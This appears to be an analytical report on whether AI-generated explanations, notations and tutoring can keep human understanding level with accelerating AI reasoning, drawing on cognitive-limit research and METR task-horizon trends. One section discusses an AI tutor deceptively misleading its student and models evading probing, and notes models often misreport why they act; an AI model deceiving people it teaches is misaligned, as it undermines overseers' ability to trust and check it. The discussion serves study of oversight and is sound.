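# Whether AI-generated explanations and representations can outgrow fixed human cognitive limits

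## What it means to understand, and which human limits are fixed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce results in mathematics and science that no person has worked through. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) recounts how, in October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science produced by one of its internal models. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A proof can pass this check even if no mathematician can say why the theorem holds. A mathematician who wants an explanation can turn to a second AI system, which can write a summary, draw a diagram, devise a notation that shortens the argument, and answer as many questions as she wants to ask.

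It is an open question how far such help can go. People have long used external representations, meaning notations, diagrams, models and displays, to help them think, and AI systems can now make these to order. They may let human understanding keep growing as machine reasoning gets longer and stranger, or they may improve it only once, after which the gap between people and machines widens. Which of these happens depends on what understanding is and on which human limits stay fixed while the machines improve.

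### What counts as understanding

A person understands a result if she can explain it, apply it to new cases, predict what changes if its conditions change, and spot errors in it, all without help. An AI system can do each of these for her on request, so we can find out what she has learned only by testing her without it.

Heidari, a computer scientist, and Mohseni, a philosopher, reach a similar definition of understanding by imagining an oracle that answers any question correctly but never gives a reason. People would use its vaccines, and should, but nobody could explain why a vaccine worked or continue the work without the oracle. Heidari and Mohseni argue that such a world lacks the ability to explain claims along with their assumptions and limits, to challenge them and reject them if necessary, and to maintain the skills this takes without depending on one particular AI system. They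 expect these abilities of a scientific community as a whole and do not require any one member to grasp everything. They do insist that the community's human members collectively have this grasp, because a group cannot understand anything if none of its members grasps any of it.

Knowing that a result is true takes much less than understanding it. A person can know a theorem holds because a reliable program checked it, just as she can know a city's population from an almanac. Doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still lack one for lithium. Heidari and Mohseni suggest calling a finding "verified" if it has passed whatever checks the community accepts, and "understood" if it is verified and people can also explain, defend and contest it. Mathematicians faced this difference in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang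 Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem because their argument had far too many cases for a person to check. Their colleagues argued over whether the two had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. They eventually accepted the proof, partly because humans had designed the overall strategy and could understand the checking program. A proof written by an AI system may have no human strategy behind it.

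Trust is a decision to rely on something, and a good track record can justify it even without understanding. A driver may reasonably trust a navigation app for years and still be unable to find her way home without it.

The feeling of understanding is probably the worst guide to whether someone understands. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) describes a similar problem in vision. People feel that they see a whole scene in sharp color because they find detail wherever they point their eyes. But dinner guests who are asked to close their eyes and describe the room turn out to have taken in little of it. A fluent explanation may well create the same illusion, because readers can go back to any step and so feel that they hold all of them in mind.

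### Working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at once. George Miller put it at about seven items in 1956, though *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* points out that he was cautious about reading much into the number. Nelson Cowan later argued for about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit because they have learned the pattern.

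The estimates of seven and about four differ partly because they describe different conditions. People manage roughly seven items when long-term memory helps them. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items stored in working memory* cites data from Cowan in which the span falls to between three and five when experimenters minimize that help and keep people from grouping the items. The span also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives spans of around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, between four and five for colors, and only one or two for shaded cubes. "About four" is an approximation, and psychologists still disagree about how to define the quantity it describes.

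Learning changes the size of chunks more than the number people can recall. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan tested recall of single words and well-learned word pairs while keeping people from rehearsing silently. People recalled about three chunks in either case, which for the pairs means about six words. When people could rehearse and had to recall the words in exact order, the pairs gave no advantage, and the limit was about eight words either way. Chen and Cowan did not try to train capacity itself, so their experiment doesn't show whether training could increase the number of chunks. Expertise in chess and other fields produces much larger chunks of the same sort.

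### Reading speed

An AI system can write an explanation in seconds, but a person still has to read it. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300.

Schooling greatly increases reading speed, but only up to a limit. In 1922 the reading researcher Guy Buswell reported a first-year pupil who read 40 words per minute and a college senior who read 369. He thought college students could learn to read 100 to 300 words per minute faster with no loss of comprehension. Later reviewers were much less hopeful about speed-reading courses, and concluded that nobody reads at over 1,000 words per minute without severe loss of understanding. *Does reading speed matter?* reports that the fastest confirmed laboratory rate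 with comprehension is no more than 800 words per minute. To reach it, experimenters had to flash words one after another at a single point so that readers did not need to move their eyes.

People study a text more slowly than they read it. Ronald Carver, who compared reading to driving in different gears, estimated a rate of 200 words per minute for learning a text well enough to pass a multiple-choice test and 138 for memorizing it. Brysbaert finds no evidence for separate gears beyond the difference between reading and scanning, so these estimates are rough at best.

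Comprehension seems more likely than eye movements to limit reading speed. Eye movements alone could explain a limit of some 280 words per minute, given about four fixations a second and about seven letters at each. But *A Lingering Question Addressed* compared reading with listening, which involves no eye movements, and found that the reading rate was very close to the most efficient listening rate. If comprehension is the limit, a faster display would help little, and an explanation would save time mainly by conveying the same result in less text, or in text that is easier to understand.

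### The rate of deliberate thought

Zheng and Meister find a similar slowness in nearly everything people do on purpose. They estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the answer to one yes/no question, so this rate is equivalent to picking one of about a thousand possibilities every second. The senses gather something like a billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times as much. Zheng and Meister discuss this gap in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*.

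Typing shows how they get the number. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits per second. How hard she strikes the keys does not count, because it makes no difference to the text. Other tasks land in the same region, give or take a factor of five:

| Task | Bits per second |
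|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits (record holder) | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Professional StarCraft play | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards (record holder) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

Memory record holders are the best evidence about training. Hardly anyone else could memorize a deck of cards after looking at it for 13 seconds, so practice clearly helps with the task being practiced. Yet even the top memory competitors process information at a rate within about a factor of two of an ordinary good typist's. Practice seems to bring a person up to the human limit on one task without raising that limit.

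Two neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, object that the estimate fits deliberate thought but not the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of the information a person handles. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes the exchange. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the case for conscious tasks convincing. Working through a proof is highly deliberate, so the objection does not weaken the estimate for that kind of task.

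The figure also depends on the method. An earlier study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates about 13 for English conversation, because it accounts for context, which makes each word easier for a listener to predict. That is an average over a few seconds of talk, and some seconds carry much more. The number is therefore reliable to an order of magnitude, and arguments that need more precision are weak.

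Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises a more interesting difficulty. The number counts only the choices that change an outcome and leaves out what each choice sets in motion. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions a second, but one decision can trigger a whole practiced sequence of turns. A short sentence can also call up a large body of knowledge that speaker and listener already share. Jiang adds that measurements of behavior cannot rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, and whether one exists is still an empirical question. Even if none does, the limit applies only to how many steps a person takes in a second. Much of what people hope for from AI explanations depends instead on how much a single step can stand for.

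### Hours

The most obvious limit is time for study. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that a person who read two books a week from the age of 8 to 78 would finish 7,280. The British prime minister William Gladstone claimed to have read 22,000, which would be very unusual. At Brysbaert's average reading rate, a person covers about 114,000 words in eight uninterrupted hours. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits every second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire less than four gigabytes.

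Training cannot give a person more hours in the day. A field can gain hours by dividing its reading among more people, but they must spend some of their time bringing one another up to date.

### Two kinds of gain

Understanding could still grow within all of these limits if each chunk, sentence or decision came to stand for more. It would then matter whether that happened once or kept happening.

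Help with understanding can bring a constant-factor gain, which multiplies what a person understands by a fixed amount, or a growth-rate gain, which makes understanding grow faster for as long as the person uses the help. The difference is like that between two savers who each have $1,000 in an account that pays 2 percent a year. The bank doubles the first saver's balance but leaves her rate alone, and it raises the second saver's rate to 4 percent. The first saver is ahead for about 36 years, then the second overtakes her and the gap keeps widening. A summary that halves the time needed to read a paper looks like the doubled balance, while a notation that made every later notation easier to learn would look more like the higher rate.

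Anyone who compared the two accounts after a year would choose the bonus. For the same reason, a tutoring trial that lasts a few weeks can measure the size of a boost but gives little evidence about whether the boost compounds. A higher growth rate also doesn't guarantee keeping up, because a third account that paid 10 percent would outgrow both.

### Four views

The most hopeful view is that better representations keep extending human understanding, because each new notation or diagram lets people think about things they couldn't before and gives them a base for the next one. Others hold that AI help speeds people up by a fixed amount while the machines accelerate, so the gap between them grows however well the AI teaches. Another worry is that an explanation simple enough for a person to follow may not match the reasons behind a complex result, and the person may have no way to tell. Some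 also think people don't need to follow every step, because they can understand a large system in layers, learning how the parts fit together and examining a part in detail only when they need to.

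## The view that better representations keep extending human understanding

A person can find the same problem easy or hard depending on how it is written, even though her working memory and speed of thought stay the same. People who hold the hopeful view conclude that some apparent limits of the brain are limits of notation, which people can change.

### Equal information, unequal effort

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, made this idea precise. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a person could work out everything in either one from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy from one is just as quick and easy from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent, because a reader can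 see the curve's peak on the graph but has to compare numbers to find it in the table.

Their main example is a pulley problem. A light weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the rope's other end helps to hold up a heavier weight. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B and then under pulley C to the ceiling. Pulley C also helps to hold up the heavier weight. The task is to work out how much heavier the second weight must be if nothing moves.

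Everyone Larkin and Simon watched try this problem drew a sketch. The heavy weight is five times the light one. If the light weight is 1 unit, the first rope pulls with 1 unit on each side of pulley A, so the rope holding pulley A carries 2. That rope pulls with 2 units on each side of pulley C, which therefore supports 4. The first rope adds 1 more, for a total of 5.

Larkin and Simon counted the work this takes for an idealized problem solver that already knows the physics. If the solver reads the facts from a list, it has to check 138 items over seven steps, mostly to find the next fact about a particular rope. If the facts are arranged by location, as in a drawing, each step leads to a neighboring spot and the solver hardly has to search. The seven inferences are the same either way. The count depends on assumptions about the solver's attention, so it doesn't measure how much faster people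 are with a sketch.

The saving should also grow with the size of the problem. Doubling the length of a list roughly doubles the time each search takes, whereas a pulley in a bigger drawing still has only a few neighbors. This is probably the best reason to think that good representations could help with very long machine arguments. They could stop each step from getting harder as the argument grows, though they would not reduce the number of steps.

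Drawings help with recognition too. In a geometry problem about two lines that cross a pair of parallel lines, most of the angles that the proof needs may be missing from the text. They appear as soon as someone draws the lines, and Larkin and Simon treat recognizing them as essentially effortless. They add that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it. Physics professors complain that their students refuse to draw diagrams, but students who haven't learned to read forces off a diagram have little reason to draw one.

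### A number game and a grid

A simple game shows how large the effect can be. Two players, Ana and Ben, take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9 that neither has already claimed. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins.

Suppose Ana opens with 8, Ben takes 5 and Ana takes 2. Ben considers 6, because with 5 and 6 he would need only a 4 to reach 15. This would lose him the game, because Ana would take the 4 to block him and could then win with either 9 (2 + 4 + 9) or 3 (8 + 4 + 3). Ben could take only one of them. To foresee this, he has to add pairs of numbers, subtract each sum from 15 and check whether the result is still free, for both players and a few moves ahead.

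Now put the numbers in a square:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. These eight lines are the only sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 with that sum, so the game is noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe. Ana holds two opposite corners and Ben holds the center. If he takes a third corner, she takes the fourth and has two ways to win. Many children know to avoid this trap by playing on a side instead. Taking 1, for example, forces Ana to block at 9, and careful play then leads to a draw.

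The square adds no information, because anyone could reconstruct it from the rules. It replaces sums that strain working memory with lines a player can see. It also lets her use what she already knows about noughts and crosses, so someone who had never played that game would benefit less.

The example supports the hopeful view better than most real problems would. Somebody had to find the square, and a hard theorem may not have anything like it. The help also comes all at once, and a player who has switched to the grid learns nothing more about the game from it.

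### Roman and Hindu-Arabic numerals

Numerals are a better test, because people have used them for centuries and built other things on them. To multiply 47 by 68 in Hindu-Arabic numerals, a student multiplies 47 by 8 to get 376, then 47 by 6 to get 282, which she writes one column to the left, where it stands for 2,820. She adds the two numbers to get 3,196. The calculation takes four products of single digits, all from a table she learned at school.

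In Roman numerals the problem is XLVII times LXVIII. Writing XL as XXXX first helps, because every symbol then adds to the total. The student multiplies each of the seven symbols in XXXXVII by each of the six in LXVIII, which makes 42 products, such as V times L, which is CCL. Multiplying by L gives her MMCCCL, by X gives CCCCLXX, by V gives CCXXXV and by III gives CXXXXI. She still has to combine these symbols and trade them for larger ones until she reaches MMMCXCVI. Someone with practice would save some of this work by handling repeated symbols together.

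Hindu-Arabic numerals make multiplication easier because a digit's column shows whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds, so the same small multiplication table works for every column. The layout also lines up the digits to be added, which makes written multiplication partly a diagram in Larkin and Simon's sense.

Roman multiplication nevertheless takes only about six times as many products as decimal multiplication, however long the numbers are, because a decimal digit corresponds on average to about two and a half Roman symbols in purely additive notation (where 4 is IIII, not IV). If this were the only difference, numerals would support the view that a new notation gives people a single boost.

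The hopeful view depends on the notations that came later. The same column rule extends to decimal fractions, and symbolic algebra gave people a compact way to write general statements about numbers. In 1637 Descartes showed how to translate between geometry and algebra, which opened up problems in both. Each notation made the next one easier to invent or to learn. This looks like a growth-rate gain, but it took centuries, during which schools, printing and the number of mathematicians also grew, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from the notations.

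### Interfaces that expose what a model has learned

New notations of this importance have been rare, and some people hope that AI will produce them much more often. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) describes an early attempt, which follows the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal that computers should augment human intellect. Carter and Nielsen distinguish this approach from using a computer as an oracle, where someone outsources the thinking by asking for a chess move or a translation. A good interface instead gives users operations that they can learn to think with.

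Their example is a tool for designing fonts. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to describe the image of a letter with 40 numbers instead of the 4,096 needed to list its pixels. A user picks some bold fonts and some that aren't bold. The tool averages the 40 numbers for each group, takes the difference between the averages and adds a little of it to any font the user wants to make bolder. Users can create other controls, such as one that adds serifs, by choosing different examples.

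The network had learned rules that a beginner would probably miss. For example, thickening every stroke of a capital A would soon fill the small triangle at the top. The tool lowers the crossbar and thickens the inside of the letter more slowly, as professional designers do to keep it legible. A user who moves the control back and forth can notice this rule and start to apply it herself.

She has to notice the rule on her own, though, because it stays implicit in the network. Carter and Nielsen wanted future systems to find such principles and make them explicit, but admitted that this was a long way off. They also warned that a model can learn the wrong thing. In some models of faces, adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling.

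They expected the best new representations to look strange at first. When Richard Feynman presented his diagrams for the interaction of light and matter at a workshop in 1948, the other physicists were baffled and preferred Julian Schwinger's conventional algebra. The two methods were mathematically equivalent, but physicists found the diagrams more powerful once they had learned them. A notation that users like immediately may therefore teach them little, and early approval ratings would be a poor way to choose among notations designed by AI.

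### New words for machine concepts

Language models allow a more direct approach, which is to give a machine's concepts their own words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim of Google DeepMind propose this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), starting from the premise that machines and people divide up the world differently. If a model has its own notion of a good answer, calling it "good" invites people to assume that it matches theirs.

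A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word and train only its embedding, using pairs of answers in which one shows the concept and the other doesn't. In their one attempt to carry a concept from machine to human, they had a model called Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good. The researchers then read a few answers and noticed that asking for an "extremely" good recipe produced an effusive one, while asking for an "extremely not" good recipe produced a refusal.

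The difference in scores is small, and the researchers did not test whether anyone who learned the word could predict Gemma's ratings. The word lets a person call up examples on demand, but she still has to work out what the examples have in common.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may be able to pick out any concept, but they consider this too cumbersome to replace new words. Without the word "house," people would have to repeat a description every time, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse." A word can turn a concept into a single chunk, but only after the person has learned it, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept does not amount to understanding it.

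In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and asked the model, Gemma, to explain them. They then replaced each word with a description based on Gemma's explanation and checked whether Gemma's behavior still changed. On average, the trained words closed 92 percent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the target, and the descriptions closed 83 percent, so ordinary English did nearly as well as the new words. But people had chosen all seven concepts and already had names for them, so the result provides little evidence about concepts that people lack.

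An explanation can work between models and still teach a person nothing. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer," Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply from a different model, Gemini, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models apparently take "lack" to mean something like brevity, which people don't.

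### A model that teaches

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want to center interpretability, the study of how models work, on the learner. Most interpretability research inspects a large language model (LLM) from the outside. In agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative over a long conversation, tracks what the user knows and where she is confused, and adapts its explanations so that she can build her own picture of how the model thinks.

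They give an example from chess. Researchers have already taught grandmasters some ideas from the chess program AlphaZero. A version that could hold a conversation might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then introduce an unfamiliar idea through puzzles just beyond what she can do alone, and answer her questions as she works. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called this range of tasks the zone of proximal development.

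Tutoring is the part of the hopeful view that could, in principle, have no upper limit. If an AI tutor can always find a next step that the learner can manage, each step extends what she can learn next. But a chain of such steps has to connect what she knows to the system's concepts, and it must be short enough to finish in her lifetime. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for a very capable system.

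Kim and colleagues offer a proposal with hypothetical examples, but they suggest a sensible test, in which a person who has talked with a model predicts how it will judge new cases. This would measure one part of understanding as this report defines it. They also concede that models often lack accurate information about why they behave as they do, so even a cooperative model may be unable to explain itself correctly.

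### Recursive human self-improvement

*StudentBench*, by Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues at Handshake AI (2026), presents the most ambitious version of the hopeful view. It uses the term "recursive human self-improvement" for a loop in which teaching technology makes people more capable, and they then use and develop the technology better. The paper gives three conditions for this loop: the technology must improve human capabilities, an improved person must be better at using the technology, and this better use must lead to consistent further gains.

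Northcutt and colleagues test only the first condition, in a trial of one-hour tutoring sessions for a graduate admissions exam. Any technology that teaches, including a textbook, meets this condition. They offer no data on the other two conditions, on which the loop depends. Carter and Nielsen had imagined a similar cycle, in which better tools for thought would help people build better AI, and called it "extremely speculative."

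Even all three conditions together might not be enough. Suppose the first round of learning raises a person's score by 10 points and every later round adds half as much as the one before. She improves every time, but her total gain never reaches 20 points. It is unclear whether this counts as "consistent further gains", but it amounts to a constant-factor gain. For understanding to keep growing without limit, the gains from later rounds must not shrink this quickly, and people who believe in the loop need a reason to think they won't.

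### If the model does not cooperate

An AI tutor that knows exactly what its student does and doesn't understand would be well placed to mislead her. Kim and colleagues reply that, as of June 2025, most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up. For high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive, they recommend inspecting the model's internals instead. They also suggest combining the two methods by altering parts of a model while it explains what is happening to it, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery, and looking for contradictions. They expect a deceptive model to struggle to stay consistent through a long, probing conversation.

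The first part of this reply limits the method to models that people already have some reason to trust, but understanding is most needed where that trust is missing. The surgery idea is better because it checks the model's statements against evidence the model doesn't control. But someone has to be able to interpret that evidence without the model's help, and the conversation was supposed to provide that understanding. The argument that a false story is hard to keep consistent also weakens as models improve, since consistency should be easier for a more capable model. Agentic interpretability seems a reasonable way to learn from a cooperative model, but a poor test of whether the model is cooperative.

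### Private notations

The other objection is that representations tailored to individuals could make it harder for people to communicate. If an AI system designs different notations for two mathematicians, each may understand a theorem better but find it harder to discuss with the other. They would also be less able to challenge each other's claims.

Larkin and Simon's work suggests that switching between notations would take considerable effort. They describe spoken Serbian and Croatian as no further apart than British and American English. But Serbian newspapers used the Cyrillic alphabet and Croatian ones the Roman, and Larkin and Simon report that each group could read the other's papers only with the greatest difficulty. Even someone who knows both alphabets struggles to read Russian in Roman letters if she has used Cyrillic only for Russian and Roman letters only for English. Training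 can fix this, but she has to learn to recognize the words all over again. Two AI-made notations for the same proof could differ much more than two alphabets do.

Kim and colleagues address a related worry, that a conversation leaves no record that others can inspect and agree on. They suggest that the model write a summary report at the end, like the notes of a meeting, and that people help to improve it. This would provide a record, but it has to be written in some notation. The learner's colleagues can't read her private notation, and translating the report into the common one loses whatever the private one made easy. An AI system could translate for each reader, but then the colleagues could discuss the theorem only for as long as they had the system.

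A private notation may still be useful as a temporary support if the learner can restate the result in common terms once she understands it. The AI system has then taught her faster, but it has not added to the language everyone thinks in. The larger gains in the history of mathematics came from notations that whole communities learned, and Feynman's diagrams became powerful in physics only after other physicists learned them. An AI system might invent a hundred such notations in an afternoon, but people would still have to choose a few and teach them to one another at human speed.

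## The view that AI help speeds people up by a fixed amount while machines accelerate

Someone can agree with the hopeful view about how much diagrams, numerals and tutors help and still expect people to fall behind. An AI-generated explanation might make a proof ten times easier to follow, but on this view that gain stays fixed while machine reasoning keeps getting harder to follow. The help therefore only delays the point at which people lose track of what the machines are doing.

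The argument is mostly arithmetic, so we can see what it assumes and how much depends on each assumption.

### What a single boost buys

Suppose a mathematician can only just follow the results that an AI system produces today, and the difficulty of those results doubles every D months. If a tool multiplies the difficulty she can handle by a fixed factor k, she can keep up until the results are k times as hard as they are now. That takes log₂(k) doublings, or D × log₂(k) months.

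If D is 4 months, a tool that doubles her understanding gives her 4 more months. A tenfold improvement gives her about 13 months and a hundredfold improvement about 27. Going from tenfold to hundredfold is probably much harder than reaching tenfold, but it adds only another 13 months.

Even this formula overstates the tool's benefit unless she starts out level with the machine and can use the tool at once. If the machine's results are already a hundred times too hard for her, a tenfold tool leaves her behind, and even a hundredfold tool brings her level only for a moment. If a tenfold notation takes her a year to learn, the results will be eight times as hard by the time she is fluent, and she will stay ahead for little more than a month.

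She could keep up if a new tool doubled her understanding every four months, on top of the gains from all the earlier tools. The hopeful view holds that something like this is possible. Hindu-Arabic numerals and symbolic algebra arrived centuries apart. AI systems could invent notations far more often, but people would still need time to learn each one.

### How fast the difficulty grows

No one has measured how hard machine reasoning is for people to understand, so any value for D has to come from a proxy. The best available proxy is the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do them.

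METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the longest record of such measurements. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. It describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

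Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who introduced the measure with colleagues at METR, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. Later data supported them. On a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 on the old set. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cybersecurity tests and counts the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI also analyzed METR's software results at the same 80 percent level and got 4.2 months, or 4 months with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview included. Four months is a reasonable round figure, though three or five would fit the evidence too.

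A broader measure gives a similar result. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, which has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success. By that rule, task length doubles every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. But the rule comes from models that METR tested, so these estimates are not fully independent of METR's results.

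The delay that a tool buys grows in proportion to D:

| Doubling time D | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 23 months | 47 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |

D may be shrinking. Researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that by October Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. If doubling the pace cut D from four months to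 two, a tenfold tool would gain people less than seven months.

The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much." Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. METR disagrees with the economists on at least one input, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But it accepts that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look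 more dramatic than it is. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch's 14, suggests a much smaller acceleration. It seems too early to replace the four-month figure with two months.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or an estimate. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times, however, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and this bias could change the doubling time too.

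Recent models have also begun to exceed what the tests can reliably measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that measuring these capabilities has become harder. AISI warns that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction," and using D to calculate two-year delays goes against that warning to some extent.

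### Why task length is only a stand-in

Perfect measurements of task length would still leave D uncertain, because the time a task takes doesn't determine how hard its result is to understand. A proof that took years to find may take an afternoon to follow, and an AI system may finish a routine job in a way nobody can understand. METR's tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Explanations in mathematics or biology may not get harder at the same rate.

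Using human time as the scale has a further problem. METR can assign a length to a task only if a person can do it or an expert can estimate how long it would take. A result that no person could have produced has no natural place on this scale, and those are the results people are most likely to need help with.

Even for machines, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The difficulty of understanding could also rise unevenly, but at different points.

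Task length also leaves out volume. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. But someone who wants to follow everything the machines do has to follow all thousand. According to the Russian report on OpenAI, the work done by the company's AI agents each day rose from half an eight-hour day per researcher to 5.7 such days.

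### The part of learning that no tool can shorten

The delay formula lets k be as large as we like, but a principle from computing, now called Amdahl's law, suggests a limit. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that if part of a program has to run one step at a time, extra processors speed up only the rest, so that part limits the speed of the whole program.

Suppose our mathematician needs ten hours to learn a proof. She spends two of them thinking through the key steps and trying them on new cases, which no tool can do for her. If AI help halves the other eight hours, she needs six in total and learns 1.7 times as fast. If it cuts them to a tenth, she needs 2.8 hours and learns 3.6 times as fast. Even if it removes them, she still needs two hours, so she can never learn more than five times as fast. In general, if a share s of the learning time cannot be shortened, the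 total speed-up cannot exceed 1/s.

If a proof that is five times as hard also takes five times as long to learn, this limit applies to k too. A tool that makes people five times as fast gains them a little over 9 months when D is 4. If only 5 percent of learning can't be sped up, the limit rises to 20, which gains them 17 months.

Nobody knows the value of s, and it surely differs between a routine proof and a new field. It is unlikely to be zero, because deliberate thought is slow and a person must have thought a result through to explain it without help.

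Amdahl's law doesn't rule out the hopeful view, because the law describes a fixed piece of work. If earlier learning lets the mathematician treat what used to be ten steps as one chunk, the two hours of thinking get shorter too. A notation that reduces the number of ideas she has to think through therefore need not be subject to the limit on tools that deliver the same ideas faster.

### When understanding grows too

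People also keep learning after the first boost. If understanding grows at rate h and difficulty at rate g, the gap closes only when h exceeds g. If the two rates are equal, the gap stays the same in relative terms, and if h is smaller, it keeps widening.

If the difficulty of a machine's results doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A mathematician whose understanding doubled every year would be doing extraordinarily well. After three years she could follow results eight times as hard as at the start, but the machine's results would be 512 times as hard. If the two had started level, the machine's results would then be 64 times as hard as the hardest she could follow.

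Even growth too slow to keep her ahead permanently can keep her ahead for much longer. With a tenfold tool and no further growth, she stays ahead for 13 months. If her understanding also doubles every year, she stays ahead for 20 months, and if it doubles every five months, for five and a half years. Someone who cares about the next few years, when people may have to make important decisions about AI, should therefore want to raise h even if it can never reach g.

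Human understanding probably does not grow at a steady percentage rate. Scientists already have to learn more than their predecessors did before they can contribute anything new, which economists call the burden of knowledge, so h may well fall as a field gets harder.

### When the help improves with the machines

The argument so far assumes that AI help stays the same while AI models improve. This seems doubtful, because a more able model might also write better explanations and teach better.

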